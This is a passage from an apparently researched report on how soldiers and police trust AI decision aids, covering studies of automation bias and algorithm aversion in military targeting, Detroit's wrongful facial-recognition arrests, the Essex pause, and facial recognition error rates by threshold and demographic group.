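In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, which trains future Army officers. They thought cadets might over-rely on AI because modern warfare puts officers under pressure to decide quickly and few of them understand the technology in depth. Alternatively, cadets might rely on it less because West Point teaches them about AI, military technology and decision-making. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people from the 2022 survey who were aged 25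 or under and had attended university.

| | Cadets | Matched civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Changed answer after advice, according to the paper's text | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| Changed answer after advice, according to its summary tables | 14% | 23% |
| Changed answer when the aid was an AI | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| Changed answer when the aid was a human analyst | 6.1% | 11.1% |
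| Changed answer when the aid was "extensively tested" | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed answer when the aid was "still being tested" | 4.6% | 11.4% |

The paper gives two sets of overall rates at which participants changed their answers and does not explain why they differ. In both sets, cadets changed their answers about 40% less often than civilians, so the comparison between the groups is more reliable than the rates themselves.

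Cadets changed their minds nearly twice as often when an aid was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still being tested, but whether the advice came from an AI or a person made no significant difference to them. Neither factor made a significant difference to the civilians. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that cadets' trust is better calibrated, since test results are a better reason to rely on an aid than whether it is a person or a machine.

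In the experiment, however, an aid described as well tested was wrong as often as one described as untested. The cadets were responding to a claim about testing, which would help them in the field only if it were true and the tests resembled the conditions they faced. An officer who relies on such claims could be misled by an inflated test report more easily than a civilian who ignores them.

Cadets were also less likely than civilians to adopt wrong advice from the AI. Kahn and colleagues looked only at the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the answer themselves. After adjusting for differences between the groups, they estimated that cadets switched to the AI's wrong answer in 8.3% of the rounds in which it gave one, compared with 18.2% for civilians. The estimate for cadets is imprecise (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%), partly because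 they made this mistake only 20 times.

The gap between cadets and civilians could be partly because the cadets were better at the task. Civilians got 52% of the practice rounds right, barely better than guessing between two answers, and people who are guessing have little reason to stick with their first answer. But the gap remained after adjusting for practice scores.

Knowledge of AI doesn't explain the gap in any simple way either. The cadets scored much higher on the background index (0.41 against 0.25), but once the analysis controlled for group, neither background in AI nor trust in it predicted who would adopt wrong advice. This casts some doubt on the hope that teaching officers about AI will protect them from automation bias, although the analysis might have missed a curved relationship like the one in the larger survey. Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training may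 explain the gap, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it.

The experiment also rewards stubbornness. The advice was right only about half the time, so anyone who could identify aircraft better than chance would have done best to ignore it. A cadet who never changed an answer would have shown no automation bias, but might do badly with an aid that was right 95% of the time. The experiment could not detect this because it did not include such an aid.

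Measuring how often people rejected correct advice should reveal this kind of stubbornness. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets and civilians showed algorithm aversion at almost the same rate, 44.4% and 45.1%, and that both groups rejected correct advice far more often than they adopted wrong advice. But these figures are hard to interpret because the paper's percentage seems to include almost every easier round with AI advice, whether or not the cadet and the AI disagreed. The 236 cadets had five easier rounds each, and an AI advised them in 44% of all rounds. That gives about 519 easier rounds with AI advice, close to the 516 that the paper uses as the base for its percentage.

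If so, a cadet who identified the aircraft correctly and kept that answer after seeing that the AI agreed would count as having rejected correct advice. The civilian figures have the same problem. Without knowing how often people and the AI disagreed, we cannot tell from these percentages how averse either group was, or whether aversion was more common than bias.

The two groups' attitudes are easier to compare, and they show again that people who trust AI more do not always rely on it more. Cadets scored slightly higher than civilians on a general measure of trust in AI (0.61 against 0.59) but changed their answers less often. They were more likely to find AI exciting and to see benefits in it, but they were also more worried about its dangers. Slightly more cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is on balance more accurate than people, while among civilians, those who agreed outnumbered those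 who disagreed by 27 percentage points.

The three-year gap between the samples is a further weakness. The civilians took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after generative AI tools had come into wide use. Kahn and colleagues argue that the comparison is still valid because identifying aircraft by their wings and tails does not depend on knowing about technology, and because the average person probably still knows little about AI. They concede that some of the cadets' greater familiarity with AI must reflect the later date. Only a new civilian sample could show whether civilians tested in 2025 would have behaved more like the cadets or would have moved from knowing nothing about AI to knowing a little, which was associated with more bias in the earlier survey.

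Finally, the cadets were volunteers. Of the 529 students invited from a compulsory international relations course, 45% completed the survey in return for a small amount of course credit. The cadets are future officers who have not operated a targeting system in a war.

### Israeli personnel and simulated strikes

Approving a strike is a different kind of decision from identifying an aircraft. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published online in July in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky recreated the interface and functions of a real decision-support system for military targeting, then asked participants to make decisions about simulated strikes.

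The researchers had described the project a year earlier in the University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* (2025). They wanted to know whether people would defer more to intelligence from an AI because it seemed objective and efficient, or prefer intelligence from human analysts because they worried about AI's limits and who would answer for its errors.

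In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from a decision-support system, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage (harm to civilians and civilian property). He and his colleagues found no evidence of automation bias. Legal scholars have often assumed that officers will rubber-stamp an AI's recommendations, but he argues that they have done so without evidence.

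The result is important because it comes from a large military sample and a realistic interface, but it does not show that these officers would catch a bad recommendation. The researchers compared how willing people were to approve strikes recommended by two sources, not whether they approved the wrong ones.

Approval rates alone don't show whether officers' caution about AI advice prevents wrong attacks. Suppose human analysts propose 100 strikes and officers approve 85, of which 70 are lawful and well founded and 15 are mistakes. When an AI makes the same 100 proposals, the officers approve only 70. If the 15 they now refuse are the mistakes, their caution has prevented every wrong attack. If all 15 are well-founded strikes, they still approve every mistake.

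The comparison also doesn't show whether people trusted either source the right amount. They could have trusted the analysts far too much and the AI only slightly too much. It is unclear whether their caution about the AI was algorithm aversion. If they had no evidence that the AI was as accurate as the analysts, it was reasonable to want more evidence before approving a strike that could kill civilians.

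In the second experiment, the researchers added explanations, an approach known as explainable AI. According to the abstract, which appears in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the explanations reduced aversion and led people to evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully. Shereshevsky goes further, claiming that more detailed information eliminated the gap between the two sources, but he cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

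Whether closing the gap is good depends on how people use the explanation. An officer who reads that a recommendation relies on a phone signal from last week can judge whether the information is out of date. Another may feel reassured by a list of reasons and approve the strike without examining them. In the used-car experiment, extra detail increased reliance without improving judgement. Kahn and colleagues also cite research suggesting that explanations can increase misplaced trust when they are simplistic or too demanding, especially among people with little background in AI.

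### Why the results differ

In a study in *Scientific Reports*, Holbrook and colleagues (2024) found that people often reversed simulated decisions to kill when an unreliable AI advised them to. This looks like the opposite of the Israeli result.

The two findings can both be true. The Israeli study compared people's response to an AI with their response to a human analyst, while Holbrook and colleagues looked at whether people would abandon their own decision after an AI disagreed. An officer might prefer an analyst's advice to an AI's but still follow bad advice from the AI when no analyst is available and they are unsure of themselves.

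The source of the advice made no significant difference to the cadets, but the Israeli personnel clearly preferred advice from human analysts. The stakes may explain part of this difference. The cadets were identifying an aircraft, whereas the Israeli personnel were deciding whether to approve an attack and saw how much collateral damage it might cause. They preferred human analysts most strongly when the potential damage was high. This fits the finding that people grow more cautious about algorithms as the stakes rise, and it suggests that tests of identification alone may not show how people behave when they have to authorise force.

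People also depend more on the source of advice when they cannot check the advice. In the easier aircraft rounds, a cadet could compare the wings and tail with a guide and see whether the recommendation was right. An officer who receives a proposed strike often has no such guide and may have to accept or reject a conclusion drawn from intelligence they have not seen, so who drew the conclusion matters more to them. This would help explain why the preference for human analysts shrank when the researchers supplied more information, though the study's other results might have different explanations.

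Skill and time also affect how much people rely on automated advice. Someone who is good at a task can ignore an aid that a novice needs, and the cadets began the aircraft test with a large advantage over the civilians. But with only seven seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft, even a skilled person may have little basis for rejecting a confident recommendation. The Patriot crews had a harder problem because the readings they could check were the same ones that had caused the software's error.

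These experiments do not settle whether soldiers trust AI too much or too little. The West Point study is reasonable evidence that some future officers resist wrong advice better than young civilians do when they can check it. The Israeli study is good evidence that military personnel do not automatically prefer a machine's judgement about a strike to a person's. Holbrook and colleagues show that people can still defer to a bad AI when the imagined consequences are lethal. None of the experiments shows how often a trained operator would approve a wrong target.

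### From a survey to combat

The cadets' survey took a median of 12 minutes, which is too short for some of the most important effects, such as complacency, to develop. In the flight simulation described earlier, complacency took about 20 minutes to appear, and an operator may work with a targeting system for months. The cadets also saw only ten aircraft, with advice that was wrong about half the time, so they didn't have the run of successes that would make a person complacent.

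The aircraft test also could not measure whether people overlook a threat because a system fails to raise an alert, since participants in the control rounds simply answered without any advice. Air defence crews depend on a system to draw their attention to the right track among many, so they can miss a threat by never looking at its track.

A survey cannot reproduce the pressure on the crew of the *Vincennes*, who were in a fight and had reason to expect an attack. Participants knew their choices would not launch a missile. Fear might make an operator cling to a mistaken belief despite the system's data, as seems to have happened on the *Vincennes*, or accept a recommendation to fire because waiting feels more dangerous. The experiments cannot show which effect would be stronger.

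Military decisions also involve more than one person. Several sailors on an Aegis ship help to identify an aircraft, and one sailor's mistaken report can shape what the others believe. Rank, orders and doctrine matter too. The Patriot crews worked under army guidance that favoured automatic engagement, whereas the cadets answered alone and nobody told them to trust the aid. Kahn and colleagues propose laboratory experiments with teams, which could test whether procedures override an individual's doubts.

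Even accurate measurements of individual decisions would leave out how many decisions officers make. In Shereshevsky's illustration, human analysts identify 100 legitimate targets in a year, while an AI system generates 50 in a day, or about 18,000 a year. If officers approved every target from the analysts and rejected half of those from the AI, they would appear strongly averse to the AI, but they would still approve about 9,000 of its targets, 90 times as many as they approved from the analysts. By this argument, an army could become more destructive even if each of its officers distrusted the software. The argument is theoretical, and Shereshevsky notes that a force determined to strike widely might do so without such a system.

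## What happens to trust after the system makes a mistake?

A police officer who stops the wrong person because of a false alert must decide whether to trust the next one. In experiments, people who had seen an automated aid make mistakes often turned down its help afterwards, sometimes even when it was still the best help available. Police forces must also decide whether to keep using a system after it makes mistakes, and those in Detroit and Essex cut back or stopped their use of facial recognition after wrongful arrests or troubling test results.

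### Losing confidence in a better forecaster

Dietvorst and colleagues studied why people reject algorithms that outperform them. In the first of their five studies, 361 people played admissions officers at a business school and predicted how well past students had done. A statistical model made predictions from the same information. Participants first saw how 15 of the model's forecasts turned out, how 15 of their own did, both, or neither. They then chose whether a cash bonus would depend on the model's next ten forecasts or on their own.

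People who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it, although betting on it would have earned them more ($1.78 on average, against $1.38). The same thing happened when participants ranked American states by airline passengers, where their errors were nearly twice as large as the model's, and when they had to choose between the model and another person. Across the five studies, 83% of the people who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better. Even these people chose the model less often than people who had not seen its results, though in one of the four studies that allowed this comparison the difference could have been due to chance.

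Some loss of confidence was reasonable. In the larger airline study, people who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it ranked only six correctly. They were just as unrealistic about themselves, expecting to get about 17 right and getting about two. In the business school study, seeing the model's errors lowered average confidence in it from 3.04 to 2.49 on a five-point scale, while seeing their own errors did not significantly lower people's confidence in themselves. After seeing the model perform, people were about equally confident in it and in the human forecaster, but most still bet on the human.

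The participants learned the right answer after every practice forecast, which officers and operators often do not. They also had to choose one forecaster for the entire paid task, whereas an officer can follow one alert and ignore the next.

An earlier set of experiments used a task closer to military work. In *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) asked university students to decide whether slides of terrain at Fort Sill, an American army base, contained a camouflaged soldier. An automated aid gave its own answer. The students at first considered the aid trustworthy, but after seeing it make errors they distrusted even reliable aids. Students who were told why the aid might err trusted and relied on it more, even when it did not deserve the trust.

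### Doubting alerts and doubting silence

Facial recognition can raise a false alert about a stranger or miss a person on the watchlist. Each error gives an officer reason to change a different habit. After several false alerts, she has reason to hesitate at the next one, but no reason to search the crowd more carefully when there is no alert. If she hears that a wanted man walked past the camera without an alert, she has reason to watch faces herself, but the next alert is no less credible.

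Suppose 10,000 people pass a facial recognition camera and ten of them are on the watchlist. The system flags eight of the ten, along with eight people who are not on the list. Half of its alerts are wrong, so the officer should treat each one with caution. But only two of the 9,984 people it does not flag are on the watchlist. If her force raises the match threshold until the false alerts stop, the system might flag only four of the ten. She could then act on alerts with more confidence, but should rely less on the lack of an alert if she is looking for someone dangerous.

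A single measure of trust would hide this difference. Sanchez, in *Factors that affect trust and reliance on an automated aid*, noted that earlier research had focused on an aid's overall error rate and had offered little more than suggestions about the separate effects of false alarms and misses. These effects may be hard to separate in practice, since an officer tired of false alerts might stop paying attention to the system.

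An officer using facial recognition is more likely to find out that she stopped the wrong person than that a wanted person walked past. Her own experience will therefore tend to make her trust the system's alerts less, without changing how much she trusts it when it gives no alert.

### A model of falling and recovering trust

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, built a mathematical model of how trust changes with each success or failure. It represents a person's trust, on a scale from 0 to 1, by a Beta distribution, a probability curve whose shape depends on two numbers, *a* and *b*. Each success adds a fixed weight to *a*, and each failure adds a fixed weight to *b*. Expected trust is *a*/(*a* + *b*). For most people, the failure weight is larger.

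Suppose, for illustration, that an officer starts with *a* = 4 and *b* = 1, and that a success has a weight of 1 and a failure a weight of 3.

| Event | *a* | *b* | Expected trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 1 | 0.80 |
| One failure | 4 | 4 | 0.50 |
| One success after it | 5 | 4 | 0.56 |
| Four successes after it | 8 | 4 | 0.67 |
| Twelve successes after it | 16 | 4 | 0.80 |
| A second failure | 16 | 7 | 0.70 |

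One failure cuts her trust from 0.80 to 0.50, and she needs twelve successes to restore it. The second failure lowers it by only 0.10, because she now has a longer record to weigh it against. An early mistake can therefore damage trust far more than the same mistake a year later.

If the system's reliability, *r*, stays constant, trust eventually settles at *r* × (success weight) / [*r* × (success weight) + (1 − *r*) × (failure weight)]. With the weights above, a system that is right 90% of the time ends up with trust of 0.75. Keeping trust at 0.80 requires a reliability of about 92%, or twelve successes for every failure. This does not prove that she underestimates the system, because a trust score of 0.75 does not necessarily mean she believes it is right 75% of the time.

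Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people who steered four simulated drones while looking for threats in the drones' images. A detector that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time helped them, and they reported their trust in it after each of 100 trials. The model predicted each person's trust from the detector's record, the person's first ten trust reports and one further report every ten trials. Its typical error was 0.072, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two older models that Guo and Yang adapted to the same data.

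The model did not fit every participant. Guo and Yang called some "oscillators" because their trust swung up and down, and others "disbelievers" because their trust stayed low whatever the drones did. A force that plans for the average officer may overlook both groups.

The model also leaves out much of what matters in an arrest or an attack. It assumes that the system's ability never changes and that a person learns the result of each task immediately. It treats every outcome as a success or a failure, so a false alert counts the same as a miss, and stopping a stranger for two minutes counts the same as jailing him. It does not include explanations, or a colleague's account of a mistake the officer never saw. It predicts what people report about their trust, which may differ from what they do.

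### Following a robot that has failed

People sometimes keep following a machine they have just watched fail. Robinette and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, had each participant follow a guide robot in an ordinary task, then filled the building with artificial smoke and set off the fire alarms. All 26 participants followed the robot in the apparent emergency, including the half it had guided badly minutes earlier. In smaller follow-up studies, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still did not leave by the safe route they had used to enter. Some volunteers followed the robot even after the experimenters told them it had broken down, according to TechRadar's *In an emergency, humans are too trusting of robots*.

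A year earlier, the same research group had found the more familiar pattern, a significant loss of trust after one robot failure in a navigation task (Robinette, 2015). Computerworld (2016) reports that when the group removed the emergency from the later experiment, participants did not trust a robot that had made mistakes.

The emergency may have changed what people did more than how much they trusted the robot. With an alarm sounding and smoke in the corridor, they had little time to think, and the robot was pointing the way. Some may also have guessed that the fire was staged and that they were safe. The volunteers were few and mostly college students, so the result is weak evidence about trained operators. Still, it suggests that a crew that complains about a system during exercises may follow it anyway when under attack, so commanders should not rely on those complaints as a safeguard.

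### Repairing trust

After a mistake, the people responsible for a system can apologise, explain the error, change the system or give users more control over it. Any of these might persuade people to use it again. Whether they should use it again depends on whether the repair helps them tell good advice from bad.

Suppose an officer receives 100 alerts. Sixty come from sharp images, and 54 of these are right. Forty come from blurred images, and only 20 of these are right. After the system makes an embarrassing mistake, she follows half the alerts of each kind and makes 37 correct stops and 13 wrong ones.

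If the supplier apologises and she goes back to following every alert, she makes 74 correct stops and 26 wrong ones. Her confidence has returned, but both figures are double those of her cautious phase, so she is no better at choosing which alerts to follow. If the supplier instead explains that blurred images cause most of the errors, she could follow only the sharp matches. She would then make 54 correct stops and six wrong ones, which is more correct and fewer wrong than in her cautious phase. That would restore calibration, provided the explanation is true and she can recognise a blurred image.

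The study of students looking for camouflaged soldiers shows how an explanation can fail to do this. People who know why an aid errs may find its errors more predictable, even if they cannot tell when one is happening. In two 2026 studies, the Israeli targeting study and the used-car experiment, extra information made people more willing to act on an AI's advice, but only the Israeli study found that it also made them more thoughtful. Neither study tested repair after a visible failure, but together they suggest that increased use is poor evidence that a repair has worked.

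Giving people some control over an algorithm's output can also make them willing to use it again. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) reported three studies in which people chose between an imperfect algorithm's forecasts and their own. People would use the algorithm if they could modify its forecasts even slightly. That is useful when the algorithm forecasts better than they do, but giving police officers a similar sense of control over a poor system might only make them more comfortable with it.

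Benk and Sokol point out that trusting a tool is only one way to handle uncertainty, and that people can also adopt rules in advance. Detroit took this approach by barring officers from arresting anyone on a facial recognition match alone. The rule applies whether or not an officer trusts the software.

### Detroit's wrongful arrests and new rules

Detroit's police department bought facial recognition software in 2017 and used it for nearly two years without a policy, according to BridgeDetroit, a local news organisation. In 2019 the city's Board of Police Commissioners approved a policy that limited searches to violent crimes and home invasions, required an analyst and a supervisor to verify each match, and stated that a match was a lead and could never be the sole basis for an arrest.

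The department nonetheless made at least three wrongful arrests after facial recognition searches. All three people were Black. Police investigating a 2018 theft from a Shinola shop ran a search on surveillance images, which returned Robert Williams as a possible match. They showed six photographs, including his, to a Shinola employee who had not been present at the theft and knew the thief only from the video. The employee picked Williams, and police arrested him in 2020. The software had also misidentified Michael Oliver in 2019, although Oliver had tattoos covering his arms and the man in the image did not. *Oliver v. City of Detroit* (Kamani, 2026), a summary of his lawsuit, reports that the city later paid him $110,000.

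Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when police arrested her in February 2023 for a carjacking she had nothing to do with. They had run video from a petrol station through facial recognition and put an old photograph of her in a line-up, and the victim picked her. She spent 10 hours in jail, according to Michigan Public's *Woman wrongly accused of carjacking loses lawsuit against Detroit police* (2025). A federal judge dismissed her lawsuit in August 2025. According to The Independent, the judge reasoned that the officer had not been immediately aware of evidence ruling Woodruff out as an accomplice. Her lawyer planned to appeal.

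Detroit police first defended the software. Biometric Update's *Detroit police change facial recognition procedure as falsely accused woman sues* reports that in 2023 the department's leaders blamed a detective and the handling of the photo line-up. This explanation was partly fair, since the 2019 policy already treated a match as only a lead. But it also protected confidence in the software, whose mistaken match had led police to show the victim the wrong woman's photo. The department then required three independent approvals before investigators could use a match.

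Williams's lawsuit led to stricter rules. Under the June 2024 settlement, according to the ACLU of Michigan, police may not arrest anyone solely because of a facial recognition result or a photo line-up that directly follows one. They may hold a line-up only if independent and reliable evidence links the suspect to the crime. The settlement also required training on the technology's risks and an audit of every case since 2017 in which police used facial recognition to obtain an arrest warrant. Williams received $300,000, and a federal court kept the power to enforce the agreement for four years, according to MIRS's *Detroit Police Settle Facial Recognition Lawsuit*.

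The department added these rules to its policy in August 2024. Figures from BridgeDetroit and from Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police* show that the department's use of facial recognition fell sharply.

| Year | Facial recognition searches |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 115 |
| 2021 | 136 |
| 2023 | 100 |
| 2024 | 28 |
| 2025 | 9 |

Searches fell 91% from 2023 to 2025, which the department attributes to the policy changes. That is plausible, but searches had already fallen by about a quarter between 2021 and 2023, and the settlement came in mid-2024. Publicity about Woodruff's arrest and the 2023 rules may have contributed. Detroit officers can also ask the state police to run searches, but the department told BridgeDetroit that its reports include these, so they should not account for the fall.

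The new rules made a match less useful, because an officer now needs other evidence before holding a line-up. Even a detective who fully trusts the software might decide that a search is not worth the paperwork, so the drop in searches does not show that officers trust it less.

The figures also do not show that Detroit now relies on the software the right amount. Ramis Wadood, a lawyer at the ACLU, welcomed the drop in searches but told BridgeDetroit that there should be none, because the technology is unreliable, especially for people with darker skin. The state police argue that a ban would force examiners to compare images by hand and slow down investigations. To weigh these claims, the city would need to know how many searches led police to the right person, but the department has no figures on how many led to an arrest or conviction.

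The searches have not clearly become more productive either. Only one of the nine searches in 2025 produced a lead, whereas 60% of the 115 requests in 2020 produced a possible match. Nine searches are too few for a firm conclusion, and a lead may point to the wrong person, as all three arrests showed. The Detroit Police Department's *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2026) for the first days of January recorded no searches that broke the policy. That count shows whether officers followed the rules, which is easier to measure than whether the matches were right.

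### The pause in Essex

Essex Police, in the east of England, stopped using live facial recognition because of a test rather than a known wrongful arrest. The public learned of the pause in March 2026, when the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, published an audit of the force. But the force had last used the system on 26 August 2025, according to its own list, cited in Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks*.

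The Essex force had earlier reported one incorrect alert in more than 383,000 match attempts, but this did not reassure critics. In May 2025 the campaign group Big Brother Watch obtained the force's assessment of whether the system might discriminate. The assessment relied on tests of different software used by other forces. Essex commissioned two independent studies of its own system. One, by researchers at Cambridge, indicated that the system was more likely to recognise Black people on the watchlist than people of other ethnicities. The other, by the National Physical Laboratory, found no statistically significant difference.

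The force said in its statement that it had paused because of the potential bias, worked with the supplier to review and update the software, and sought further academic assessment. It said it had then revised its policies and was "now confident" that it could resume. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition rollout widens as police oversight rules take shape*, which covers events up to late October 2026, repeats the force's statement of confidence but records no new deployment in Essex.

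Pausing while the evidence was mixed was a reasonable precaution. The decision to resume is harder to judge because the force's statement included no measurements showing that the updated software treated people more equally. The force may have good evidence for its confidence, but the public cannot adjust its trust to match evidence it has not seen. People in England and Wales seem to want such evidence. In research described in the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026), 53% named accuracy as a top factor in regulating police facial recognition, ahead of officer training (35%) and safeguards against bias (33%).

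### Errors that nobody discovers

Cambridge researchers found the problem with Essex's system by sending 188 actors past the police cameras. Because they knew which actors were on the watchlist, they could count how many of those actors the system missed. It recognised only 50.7% of them, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. Officers on an ordinary deployment could not have noticed these misses, because the system gives no alert when it misses someone. They could investigate a false alert, though, and Essex Police (2026) list an internal review of one from October 2024 among their evidence.

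In the Beta model, hidden errors can greatly inflate trust. With the same weights as before, if a system is right 90% of the time and a person discovers every error, trust settles at 0.75. If they discover only one error in five and count the rest as successes, the system seems to be right 98% of the time, and trust settles at about 0.94. If the system then deteriorates until it is right only 80% of the time, trust falls to 0.57 when every error is visible, but only to 0.89 when four in five are hidden. This is still higher than the 0.75 for the more accurate system when all its errors were visible.

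Dietvorst and colleagues observed that people should be much more willing to use algorithms they have not seen err. They meant this optimistically, since the models they studied performed better than the people who rejected them. In policing and targeting it is also a warning, because users can go on trusting a system whose mistakes they never discover.

Detroit's three known wrongful arrests became known because the people arrested could show that police had the wrong person, and then sued. The audit of warrants going back to 2017 could uncover mistakes that nobody had challenged. When BridgeDetroit asked about the audit in 2026, the police department confirmed that it was complete but could not immediately provide a summary of its findings.

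## How often is a facial recognition match wrong?

Police cannot tell from a supplier's claim of "99% accuracy" how many of a facial recognition system's alerts will be wrong. Suppose 100,000 people walk past a camera and 20 of them are on the watchlist. A system that never raised an alert would be right about 99.98% of the passers-by but would miss all 20 people on the watchlist.

The false alert rate is the share of people not on the watchlist who trigger an alert anyway. It is easy to confuse with the share of alerts that are false, which is the figure an officer needs when she gets an alert on her phone. That share also depends on how many wanted people walk past. If the system detects 90% of the 20 wanted people, it raises 18 true alerts, and the number of false alerts depends on the false alert rate.

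| False alert rate | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 18 | about 1,000 | 98% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 18 | about 100 | 85% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 18 | about 10 | 36% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 18 | about 1 | 5% |

The system in the top row wrongly flags about 1% of the people who are not wanted. College of Policing guidance, which the National Physical Laboratory uses as a benchmark, suggests keeping that rate below 1 in 1,000 in most operations. A force could just meet that guideline and still find that more than four in five of its alerts were wrong.

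The share of alerts that are wrong depends as much on how many wanted people pass the camera as on the software. At a false alert rate of 1 in 10,000, about 5% of alerts would be wrong if 200 of the 100,000 people scanned were on the watchlist instead of 20, and about 85% would be wrong if only two were. A police force can therefore reduce its share of wrong alerts by putting the camera van where a larger proportion of passers-by are wanted.

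A longer watchlist raises the false alert rate, because the software compares each passer-by with more photographs. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) tested NEC's NeoFace, which police in London and South Wales use. At a threshold of 0.60, the software detected 89% of the volunteers on the watchlist. Mansfield estimated one false alert per 6,000 people with 10,000 photographs on the list, and one per 60,000 with 1,000.

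### What police forces report

Police figures from street use look much better than most of those in the table. The Metropolitan Police, London's main force, had 2,077 live alerts in 2024–25, of which ten (fewer than one in 200) were false, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science research office. As a share of all faces scanned, POST puts the false alert rate at 0.0003%, or about one in 330,000. Computer Weekly's *Met pushes ahead with major facial-recognition expansion* (2026) reports that more than 470,000 people walked past the force's cameras during a six-month pilot in Croydon, with one false alert and over 170 arrests.

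At Mansfield's rate for a 10,000-photograph watchlist, the Croydon crowd would have produced nearly 80 false alerts. A shorter watchlist, a higher threshold or newer software could explain much of the difference. Mansfield's estimate was also imprecise, because it was based on 12 false alerts involving seven people. Whatever the reason, the Met's figures are good evidence that most of its live alerts are correct.

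These figures leave out the people the system missed. If it detected 89% of those on its watchlists, as in Mansfield's test, then about 255 wanted people walked past without an alert, in addition to the 2,067 it correctly flagged.

Arrest totals are even harder to interpret. Hampshire's force scanned 406,001 faces in 20 deployments over a year and recorded 26 arrests, or about one for every 15,600 faces, according to Biometric Update. Its report doesn't include a count of false alerts, so readers can't calculate what share of Hampshire's alerts were wrong. Four of the deployments, in Southampton, produced 20 confirmed alerts but only nine arrests. Officers may have had good reasons not to arrest the others, so those alerts were not necessarily mistakes. In Suffolk, police recorded four arrests across three operations in August 2026, but two came during a deployment in which the system raised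 no alerts.

Police counts of false alerts include only the errors that someone discovered. Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight* reports that the government keeps no central record of arrests or convictions from live facial recognition. National figures therefore cannot show how many of these arrests led to convictions.

### Searching for one face among millions

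Retrospective searches are a harder problem. British police run about 25,000 a month on the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million photographs of people taken in custody, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on its software. They search with pictures from CCTV, phones, doorbells and social media.

Suppose the software has a one-in-a-million chance of scoring a stranger above the match threshold. A search of a 10,000-person watchlist then has about a 1% chance of producing a false match, while a search of 19 million photographs produces 19 false matches on average. NIST notes that larger databases tend to produce higher scores for the wrong people, because they contain more people who look alike. The police can raise the threshold to exclude those people, but this may also exclude the right person if their picture is blurred.

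Image quality makes a large difference, even when people stand closer to the camera than they usually do in CCTV footage. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports that the best algorithm in NIST's mugshot test missed the right person about once in 30 searches when matching kiosk pictures to visa photographs, compared with once in 500 for mugshots.

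Recent algorithms can match some difficult pictures. Grother (2026), of NIST, put his own 2004 portrait into a database of 12 million other people. Algorithms from about 2023 ranked it first when he searched with pictures in which he wore sunglasses, stood in shadow or turned his head 60 degrees. This was a demonstration with pictures of one man, so it does not give an error rate.

Grother also describes searches that use no threshold. The software then returns the closest faces in order, however weak the resemblance, even if the police have never photographed the suspect. In a list of 200 different people, at least 199 are not the suspect. The search succeeds if the suspect is near the top, and an officer must then pick him out.

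### Error rates by ethnicity, sex and threshold

NIST tests algorithms that companies choose to submit. In August 2026 IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French supplier, announced that it had come first in all of NIST's mugshot searches, including one against 12 million people. It also claimed a top-tier result for fairness in false matches. This is the company's own account, but it is consistent with the long decline in error rates that NIST has recorded.

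Despite those improvements, error rates still differ between groups. The Federation describes results from March 2025 in which the ten best algorithms falsely matched West Africans about 23 times as often as Eastern Europeans, on average, and women 4.6 times as often as men. Missed matches differed much less between groups. The gaps in false matches may partly reflect different cameras or mislabelled photographs in different countries. One company's chief scientist told the Federation that the racial gap in practice was closer to 1.5 times.

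Britain's National Physical Laboratory has tested several police algorithms on the same 401 volunteers, against a database of about 180,000 custody photographs. Its *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) covers the Cognitec algorithm that the Police National Database uses. The table shows how often the algorithm found the right person when that person was in the test database, and how often it returned a false match when the person was not.

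| | Threshold 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right person found | 91.9% | 97.4% | 99.0% | 99.8% |
| False match, everyone | 0.0% | 0.2% | 2.7% | 32.6% |
| False match, Black women | 0.0% | 1.2% | 9.9% | 71.6% |
| False match, Black men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 26.8% |
| False match, Asian women | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.0% | 48.0% |
| False match, Asian men | 0.0% | 0.4% | 5.3% | 38.6% |
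| False match, White women | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 14.9% |
| False match, White men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 8.4% |

At a threshold of 0.80, a search with a Black woman's picture was about 100 times as likely to return a false match as a search with a White woman's. A false match puts a stranger in the database at risk, rather than the woman in the picture, and that stranger usually belongs to the same demographic group. Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed the false matches, but the algorithm still missed some groups more often than others. It found 99% of Asian men and only 83% of Black men.

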